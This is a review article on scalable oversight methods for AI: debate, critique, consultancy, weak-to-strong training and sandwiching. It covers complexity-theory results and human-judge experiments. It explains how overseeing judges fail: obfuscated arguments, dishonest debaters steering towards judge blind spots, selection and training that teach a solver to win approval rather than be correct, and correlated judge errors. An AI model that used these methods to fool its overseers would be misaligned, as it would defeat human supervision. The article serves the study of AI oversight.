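# Performance limits and adversarial vulnerabilities of scalable oversight methods

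## What scalable oversight is and how its failures are measured

Scalable oversight aims to help people, or AI models weaker than the one under review, judge work they could not reliably judge alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach and surpass human-level performance. Most proposed methods use a second AI system, or a second copy of the same one, to help check the work.

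Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. Scalable oversight is needed because this works only as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, where human raters could not say with confidence whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The raters could still score the code, and the model would learn from the score. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

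Raters' random errors do limited harm because they tend to average out over a long training run. Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn them. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings.

### The main methods

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, divided tasks into three groups. A person can demonstrate tasks in the first group, and a model can learn them by imitation. In the second, a person can only judge the result, such as a robot's backflip. In the third, a person may miss a subtle flaw in an answer even when the answer is explained, and they proposed debate for these tasks. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a judge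 then picks the winner. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, not weigh everything that bears on the choice. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical question.

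Critique is a simpler method in which a critic looks for flaws in one answer and reports them to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so it is unclear which effect is larger as models grow.

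Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for comparison, not as a proposed solution. A single AI system argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent replies. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This makes the baseline harsh, which may explain some of debate's measured advantage over it. Elasky and colleagues therefore use "open" consultancy, where the model defends the answer it produced.

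Weak-to-strong training leaves the poor supervision unchanged and relies on the stronger model to generalise beyond it. Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small model on true labels, use it to label new examples, and fine-tune a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also train the larger model on true labels to measure what it could have achieved. The hope is that the large model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to draw it out, but it might instead learn to copy the small model's mistakes.

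### Testing a method when somebody knows the answer

Researchers want these methods for questions whose answers nobody can check, but they have to check the answers to know whether a method worked. The usual workaround is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result.

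Bowman and colleagues ran a first, relaxed version. Participants could chat with a language model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and gave participants up to five minutes per question.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
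| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The teams scored higher than either the people or the model alone, but well below the experts. The study was small, with four participants per task after the researchers dropped one from each group for scoring too well unaided. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. They also sometimes accepted the model's false claims when these were stated confidently.

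Other experiments create the capability gap differently. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story but hid it from the judge, so that access to the text stood in for expertise. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had a smaller model judge a stronger one on mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, because anyone who had such answers in practice would train on them. The weak judge stands in for a person overseeing a superhuman system, or for a previous-generation model supervising its successor, which may be the more realistic case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead defines the gap by benchmark scores, and reports that it was narrow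 among proprietary models.

All of these stand-ins are inexact. Burns and colleagues note that today's strong models may not know how to imitate a small model's errors, whereas a future model will probably know human errors very well. Their models had also seen human-level work in their training data, which may have made good performance artificially easy to elicit. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and the model it oversaw had similar architectures and training data, and that mathematics has definite right answers, which value judgments often lack. Once models surpass every expert, sandwiching has no reference group. Cotra expected that methods that had worked across several domains and levels of human skill would probably keep working for models a little above the best humans. That is a reasonable expectation, but it is much less secure for models far above the best humans.

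### Ceilings and vulnerabilities

In an invented example, a judge marks 1,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems, of which 500 are correct. The judge reaches the right verdict on 700 alone and on 800 with a critic's help. Adding a second round of criticism and a stronger critic leaves the figure at 800. The judge has reached a performance ceiling, meaning that more help no longer improves its accuracy, even though nobody is trying to fool it. Its remaining mistakes may come from steps it cannot follow however well anyone explains them, or from obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can locate it.

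Now the developer uses the same judge and critic to train the solver. Half the solutions are still correct, but the judge accepts 800 solutions instead of 500, and only 660 of its verdicts are right, 140 fewer than before. The solver has learned to write what this judge approves of. This loss of accuracy is an adversarial vulnerability because it appears once somebody selects or trains outputs for approval. It can happen even if the solver does not intend to deceive.

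Bowman ended the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* with two questions that match the two cases. One was whether the simplest argument for an answer might be too complex for any judge. The other was whether human judging has blind spots that training cannot remove.

A method can perform well on ordinary outputs and still fail under training, so an experiment that measures only the first 800 verdicts can find the performance limit without measuring the vulnerability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its results concern average-case robustness and leave the worst case open, because its debaters argued fixed, assigned statements.

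### Accuracy, error rates and the performance gap

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. The difference between accuracy and these error rates matters most when the solver is good. Suppose 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct. One judge accepts everything, while another rejects 80 of the 100 wrong solutions and 100 of the 900 correct ones.

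| | Accepts everything | Checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 11% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.54 |

The useless judge scores best on accuracy, which is why Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct answers and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four combinations of verdict and truth. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0.

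Real judges show the same imbalance in their errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were false positives. *SLMJury* (2026) found a milder imbalance in its three best small judges, which accepted a wrong answer in 60–65% of their errors. False positives are worse for training because, as Elasky and colleagues observe, they teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives withhold a reward it had earned.

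A low false-positive rate is not enough either, since a judge can get one by rejecting nearly everything. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving AI overseers a detailed procedural trace cut the share of flawed work they let through from 1.4% to zero but raised the share of sound work they flagged from 39% to 60%. When half the work is flawed, that trade is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as flagging sound work.

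To compare training methods, researchers often report the performance gap recovered:

(method − baseline) ÷ (true-label training − baseline)

A score of zero means no improvement on the baseline, and one means that the method did as well as training on true labels. Kenton and colleagues report peak accuracies of 0.7263 for ordinary RLAIF, 0.7474 for debate training and 0.7730 for training on true answers. Debate therefore recovered 0.0211 of a gap of 0.0467, or 45%, although the gain was only about two percentage points of accuracy. The percentage recovered also depends heavily on the baseline, so results from two papers are comparable only if their baselines are. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own performance as the baseline. The judge in the debate experiment solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself, and the same debate run would have recovered 76% of the gap if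 measured from there.

### What selection does to an error rate

Selecting outputs by a judge's score can make the judge more likely to accept a wrong solution, even if its error rate on each presentation stays the same. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 10% of presentations of a wrong solution. In best-of-N selection with N = 8, the solver writes up one such solution in eight ways, and the developer keeps the version that the judge scores highest. If the judge's errors are independent, it rejects all eight with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so it accepts at least one version 57% of the time. With four versions the figure is 34%, and with 32 it is 97%.

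The 57% figure assumes independent errors. Real errors are not independent, so the true rate can be higher or lower. Suppose one wrong solution in ten fools the judge however the solver presents it, and the other nine never do. Eight tries then gain nothing, and the rate stays at 10%. If half the wrong solutions have a 20% chance of fooling the judge per presentation and the rest have none, the average for a single try is still 10%, but best-of-eight gives 42%. Such clustering always pulls the result of random draws below the independent figure. A search that learns from each verdict does not draw at random and may do better than 57%. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) measured the effect of selection with the underlying work held fixed in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, and found that it could raise wrongful acceptance several-fold.

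A judge's errors can cluster on a few items: in Zhu's data, five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Different judges' errors are also correlated. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Adding judges to a panel therefore protects less against errors than it would if the judges erred independently.

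False positives also limit selection when nobody is gaming anything. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that if a checker sometimes passes wrong answers, drawing more attempts cannot push accuracy past a fixed bound, whatever the computing budget. Iyengar gives the exact formula for a system that draws N separate solutions to a problem and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let a be the chance that a given solution is correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The system then succeeds with probability

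(a ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose the solver is right 20% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.18 and s is 0.26. One attempt succeeds 18% of the time and eight attempts succeed 63% of the time, but more attempts can't raise the success rate above 69%. On a harder problem, where the solver is right only 5% of the time, the limit with the same judge is 32%. The limit falls as the solver gets weaker, even if the judge's error rates stay the same.

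## Mathematical results on debate and the assumptions they need

The limits calculated so far assume the judge's error rates are fixed. In a debate, an opponent who points out mistakes could lower those rates. Researchers have tried to prove when debate leads a weak judge to the right verdict, and their proofs depend on assumptions about what the debaters can compute and how the judge errs.

### Debate can decide any problem in PSPACE

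Complexity theory groups problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and researchers believe it is far larger than either.

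Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right verdict after a debate of polynomially many turns if both debaters play optimally. A debater plays optimally by always making the move that does best against the opponent's best replies, which in general takes unlimited computing power.

The proof builds up the debate turn by turn. If Alice makes one statement and the judge then decides, the judge can handle problems in NP, because Alice can supply a solution to check. If Bob may reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply:

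there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts (q, x, y)

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". By a standard theorem, every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this kind with polynomially many turns, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer to q is yes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version of the example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

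| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The tree of sub-claims has 16 end points, and the judge looked at only one. For a range of about a billion numbers, 30 such splits would be enough. If Alice had said six, her count for each half would have been right too, and Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

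The theorem shows that a judge can supervise answers it could not check alone. But Bob wins this debate because he can count the primes himself and always knows which half is wrong. The theorem's judge is also an algorithm chosen to fit the problem, and it never makes a mistake, whereas human judges are fallible and can't be designed for the problem. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

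### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. A long chain of reasoning shows the difficulty:

1. Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must hold. Each step looks 99% likely to anyone who examines it.
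2. Bob knows the answer is false because he worked out the right one by another route. At least one of Alice's steps must therefore be wrong, but he does not know which.
3. The judge asks Bob to point to the error. He can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.
4. They examine one step. If a single step is flawed, a random choice finds it one time in 100. Otherwise the step holds up and Alice appears to be right.

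The judge could dismiss all arguments of this kind, but honest debaters need them too. Suppose Alice is right and all 100 of her steps are sound. A dishonest Bob can still say that there must be a mistake but he can't find it. The judge sees almost the same debate in both cases.

The 37% also depends on the steps being independent. If they are not, the chance that the whole argument holds could be anything from zero to 99%, and the judge cannot narrow that range by looking at single steps. Even if the steps are independent, the judge has to be 99.9% sure of each one to be 90% sure of the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments in which the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in the final sub-claims, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

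Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater shows that a reliable test finds the number composite. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors are. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments that depend on it. They worried more about their physics arguments because they could find no feature that distinguished the dishonest ones.

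If an argument fails only when at least 20 of its 100 steps are wrong, ten random checks will find an error about 90% of the time. If an argument is short, the judge can check every step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted for these two kinds of argument, but that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

Debaters limited to polynomial time can only establish conclusions in MA, the class of problems whose proofs a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. Obfuscated arguments therefore rule out applying the PSPACE theorem directly to debaters with limited computing power. They do not show that debate usually fails, and Barnes and Christiano did not measure how often such arguments succeed. Later experiments have not settled this, and Irving has commented that experiments since the original debate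 paper were too underpowered to detect the problem.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. They model human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers one question at a time, and count how many questions the judge must ask.

Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Its instructions call for 10,000 human judgements, such as whether a particular study has clear flaws. Checking all of them would be too expensive. Instead, Alice writes out the whole review and predicts what a person would say for each judgement. Bob may then point to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge consults a person about only that step.

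A debate protocol of this kind must satisfy two conditions. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice must persuade the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no, an honest Bob must ensure that Alice persuades the judge with probability at most s, whatever she does. Here c is above one half and s is below it. Only the dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power.

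For a task of T steps, the number of questions people must answer stays constant as T grows. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, or about 130,000 for the caffeine review, ignoring constant factors. The result also covers people who answer inconsistently. In that case, Alice predicts the probability of each answer, and if Bob disputes a prediction, the judge tests it by asking the same question repeatedly.

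For tasks of this kind, one can prove that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the proof assumes that the honest debater can write out the complete argument in steps that a person can judge. A trained model may reach an answer through a shortcut it learned from a huge number of examples, and the full justification may be far too long to write.

Recursion reduces the number of steps the debaters must write out, but it exposes debate to obfuscated arguments. Suppose the model's own reasoning takes 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person, so that a full justification has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice lists her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands only that one, for a total of about 2,000. But Alice can now include steps whose truth neither debater knows, and Bob cannot tell which one to dispute. Doubly-efficient debate is therefore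 safe from obfuscated arguments only where the honest debater can produce the full argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the error. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob states how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
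3. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest off.
4. They debate that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice gains when Bob's probabilities are wrong, so Bob does best if they are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims he rates at 90% are true. In the 100-step example, Bob can rate every step at 99%, which makes the whole argument 37% likely. To beat him, Alice has to pick a step where 99% is a bad estimate, but she has no good way to do so because she does not know where the error is either.

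*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarises the guarantee. A prover who makes false claims loses on average against a well-calibrated estimator, while a prover who makes true claims wins on average, but only if the breakdown into sub-claims is valid and stable. A breakdown is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly change the verdict on the main claim.

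The 100-step argument is not stable. If Bob rates each step at 99.9% instead of 99%, the probability that all 100 are correct rises from 37% to 90%. To win with 100 sound steps, an honest Alice would have to show that Bob's estimate for one of them was 0.9 percentage points too low, and no human judge can reliably see a difference that small. She needs a different argument that still works if the estimates are slightly off. The protocol stops the dishonest argument, but the guarantee does not cover honest arguments that are equally fragile, so true answers with no stable argument may lose.

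Prover-estimator debate can create stability by supporting each sub-claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. For example, if nine independent pieces each point the right way 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. If all nine come from the same source, the majority is right only 80% of the time, though the judge sees nine pieces of evidence in both cases. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* describes this weakness. Its author does not work on debate and had no specialist check the analysis, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already acknowledged that the judge cannot verify independence by asking people, and listed this as an open problem.

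The prover must also know how to answer the sub-claims correctly. Irving explains that without this requirement the theory would prove too much. A mathematician could make almost any problem stable on paper by rewriting it in an algebraic form with plenty of independent evidence, even though the prover could not work out any of the new sub-claims.

The guarantee also assumes that the estimator has learned the best response to the prover. Guan and Hou tried to train both roles on questions about long stories, using language models with one, three and eight billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the smallest model. The prover barely changed during training, and in a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model its sub-claims drifted away from the claims they should have supported. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives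 and the training method rather than to scale. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models were small and the debates shallow. They accept that the result does not refute the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

Doubly-efficient debate limits how often the judge consults a person. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a related measure, debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits of the debate that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

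A judge can decide any problem in PSPACE/poly by inspecting only on the order of log n bits, where n is the size of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one extra piece of fixed advice for each input size. Any function that depends on its whole input also requires at least on the order of log n bits. For a function that a circuit of s logic gates can compute, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

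Proving that debate takes much more reading than this will be hard, because a proof that some problem in P requires the judge to read even log₂(n) + 6 bits would give new lower bounds on circuit size. Finding such bounds is a central problem in complexity theory, and progress on it has been slow. The theory therefore gives little reason to think that the length of a debate alone will overwhelm the judge. It does not measure how long a human judge needs to understand the few bits that must be read, and somebody still has to produce the rest of the debate.

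A judge who reads so little also depends heavily on each reading being correct. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits, it gets all of them right only 79% of the time. Reading each bit several times would fix this only if the mistakes are random.

### Systematic errors by the judge

Even a complete solution to obfuscated arguments would not correct a judge who always makes the same mistake, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a separate condition.

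Suppose a judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, and is right about every other number up to 128. There are 31 primes in that range, but Alice claims there are 32. Each time she divides her count between parts of the range, she puts the extra prime in the part that contains 91. Bob correctly disputes that part each time, until only 91 is left and the judge rules for Alice. A dishonest debater can therefore win every time even though the judge is wrong about fewer than 1% of the numbers.

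Irving and colleagues found something similar in their only experiment with AI debaters. Two programs argued about which digit was in an image, and revealed six pixels between them to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with debate. With random pixels, the errors involved many different digits, but the successful lies in debate mostly passed off other digits as 8s or 9s. The researchers thought the likely cause was a rule against revealing blank pixels. Without that rule, an honest debater could have ruled out an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

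In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris describes the general problem that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop this idea in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they argue that the judge's accuracy on the claims a dishonest debater can reach matters, rather than the judge's average accuracy. Testing whether debaters can exploit real human biases in this way requires experiments such as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

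**Tolerating a known rate of error.** In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a debate designed to tolerate the judge's errors without anyone knowing where they are. The method assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, chooses in advance up to that fraction of the questions. If the debate reaches one of them, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors on any set of questions up to that fraction.

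This protects the judge who is wrong about 91. With ε at 1%, Bob can choose 91 and overrule the judge when the debate reaches it. But he can also use this power against an honest Alice. If she correctly says that there are 31 primes, Bob can choose 97, declare that it is not prime, and win. Alice needs an argument that does not rest on any single number. Tolerating errors means giving up some true conclusions, and how many depends on how often true conclusions have more than one independent line of support.

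A second difficulty is that the fraction depends on which questions are counted. If people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, they are still wrong on 10,000 out of a million, and a debate asks so few questions that all of them could be among those 10,000. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume an error rate for those questions. It is also unclear how to set ε when nobody has the true answers. One suggestion is to raise it until the system stops being useful and then reduce it slightly, but the level of protection then depends on how much the system can have while staying useful. The proposal shows that a protocol can in principle survive a limited number of systematic errors, but relying on this requires a justification for the limit.

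Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a jury deciding by majority vote might do better than a single judge. This works when jurors make different mistakes. If each of 11 jurors independently has a 30% chance of being wrong about a claim, the majority is wrong only 8% of the time. But a dishonest debater will look for claims that mislead most people. If each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong about such a claim, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Voudouris also points out that a jury can amplify shared biases.

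Correlation also limits what a jury gains when its members are usually right. *SLMJury* gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error, where K is the number of judges, ε is now each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ K

When ρ is zero, the variance keeps falling as the panel grows, but when ρ is 0.5, a panel of any size has a higher variance than two independent judges. In the paper's tests, the best three-judge panel of AI models was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best of its AI judges outperformed the whole panel, because majority voting diluted that judge's vote with correlated votes from weaker judges.

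A jury therefore needs members who make different mistakes, which is the reason to make it diverse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports some early evidence for this from panels of seven AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels built from one model fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. The diverse panels varied both the models and their assigned personas, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. This result, like the paper's others, doesn't show what happens in the worst case, when debaters look for blind spots that the whole panel shares.

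### Learning from the verdicts

The results so far concern a single debate whose players already know how the judge decides. In training, however, the models have to learn what is true from a series of verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that this omission matters because an advanced AI's advantage over people will probably come from what it has learned about the world, not from an ability to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE.

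Lechner and colleagues model debate as a series of rounds, each with a new question. One debater proposes an answer, both give arguments, and a judge delivers a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer and know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges. Each possible judge corresponds to one version of the truth, though several may share the same version. A mistake is a round in which the proposed answer is false. Lechner and colleagues define a "debate learning dimension" that equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, provided the two debaters cooperate and the verdicts are correct.

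Competing debaters can do much worse. The usual objective rewards the responder for defeating the proposed answer. In the worst case, the proposer always has an argument that nobody can refute, so the responder loses every round whatever it does. Judged by this worst case, all of its strategies are equally good, including one that lets false answers pass. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which this produces false answers in at least a quarter of rounds on average, however long training continues.

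Penalising the responder only for losses it could have avoided fixes that case. In a second case, competing debaters with the improved objective can still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. These artificial examples disprove the assumption that competition is always the best way to learn from a judge, but they don't show how often it fails in practice. Cooperation also brings a risk that the model leaves out, since debaters that share a goal other than finding the truth would have no reason to expose each other.

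Incorrect verdicts lead to more mistakes in debate learning than incorrect labels do in standard online learning. For any dimension d, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which the learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but on the order of k × d mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. If d is 10 and k is 100, that is around 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, 100 wrong labels on a problem of similar difficulty would lead to about 140 mistakes. A debate learner gets less information because the judge's verdict depends on the arguments as well as on the truth.

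Random errors by the judge can also cause mistakes. In another of their examples, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average when the judge is always correct. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts on average, in rounds drawn at random beforehand, every strategy makes at least 1.5k mistakes. Random errors by raters may average out in ordinary training, but they are not guaranteed to do so when a model learns through debate.

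Cooperating debaters also have a randomised strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any set of judges with dimension d. When d is low, the number of mistakes therefore stays roughly in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts. However, nobody has calculated d for human judges, and the proof gives no such limit for debaters trained to compete.

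## Experiments with human judges

The proofs assume how the judge behaves. Researchers have to run experiments with human judges to learn how often people side with the right debater, and what sways them when they do not.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The earliest results on the QuALITY questions were negative. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a story write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate, although short excerpts from the story did. A follow-up from the same year, *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were still about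 as accurate without the arguments as with them.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed the task by hiding the story from the judge entirely. Human debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could ask questions over several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Debate showed no benefit when AI models replaced the human debaters.

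A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues also found a benefit from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo debated questions about science-fiction stories for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. A software tool marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. Of 30 recruited judges, 21 passed a test phase that selected for agreement with each other and quality of explanations. These 21 gave 953 verdicts in the final experiment.

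With no help, these judges were right 60% of the time. Consultancy raised that to 78% and debate to 88%. Debate beat consultancy both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048), where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Judges in debates were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Confident verdicts were more often right. In debates with a finished transcript, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

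Between 2022 and 2024, the judges lost all access to the story and got weeks of practice, while the debaters gained more turns and a way to prove that a quotation was genuine. These changes came together, so comparing the papers cannot show which mattered most. Quotations are a good candidate, because excerpts had already helped in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, and when judges in the 2024 debates chose wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotes. Khan and colleagues expect debate to fail without verified evidence in a setting like theirs, because a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to notice.

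A single consultant who was wrong half the time still raised human accuracy by 18 points, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10, so much of the gain did not depend on having two debaters. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting such a model's own honest answer than by reading a debate. Debate is therefore useful only if the model might not give its honest answer. The debaters in this experiment, however, had gone through ordinary training that favours honesty, and argued for false answers because they had been told to.

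**More persuasive debaters.** In the half of the experiment with AI judges, Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters make judges more or less accurate. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was 48% without help, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. They then built 20 debaters of different strength and rated them by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Debaters had higher ratings when defending right answers than wrong ones, and the difference grew as they became more persuasive overall. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were copies of a more persuasive model.

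In consultancy, by contrast, the same selection made judges less accurate, and it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. This is some of the best evidence that an opponent protects a judge when arguments are selected for approval, and the result held for AI judges whose preferences weren't used in the selection. But choosing the best of a few versions is much weaker optimization than training, and people may not respond to persuasion as these AI judges did.

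### Helping people to find errors

Two experiments counted the flaws people found with help from a model trained to critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics for computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

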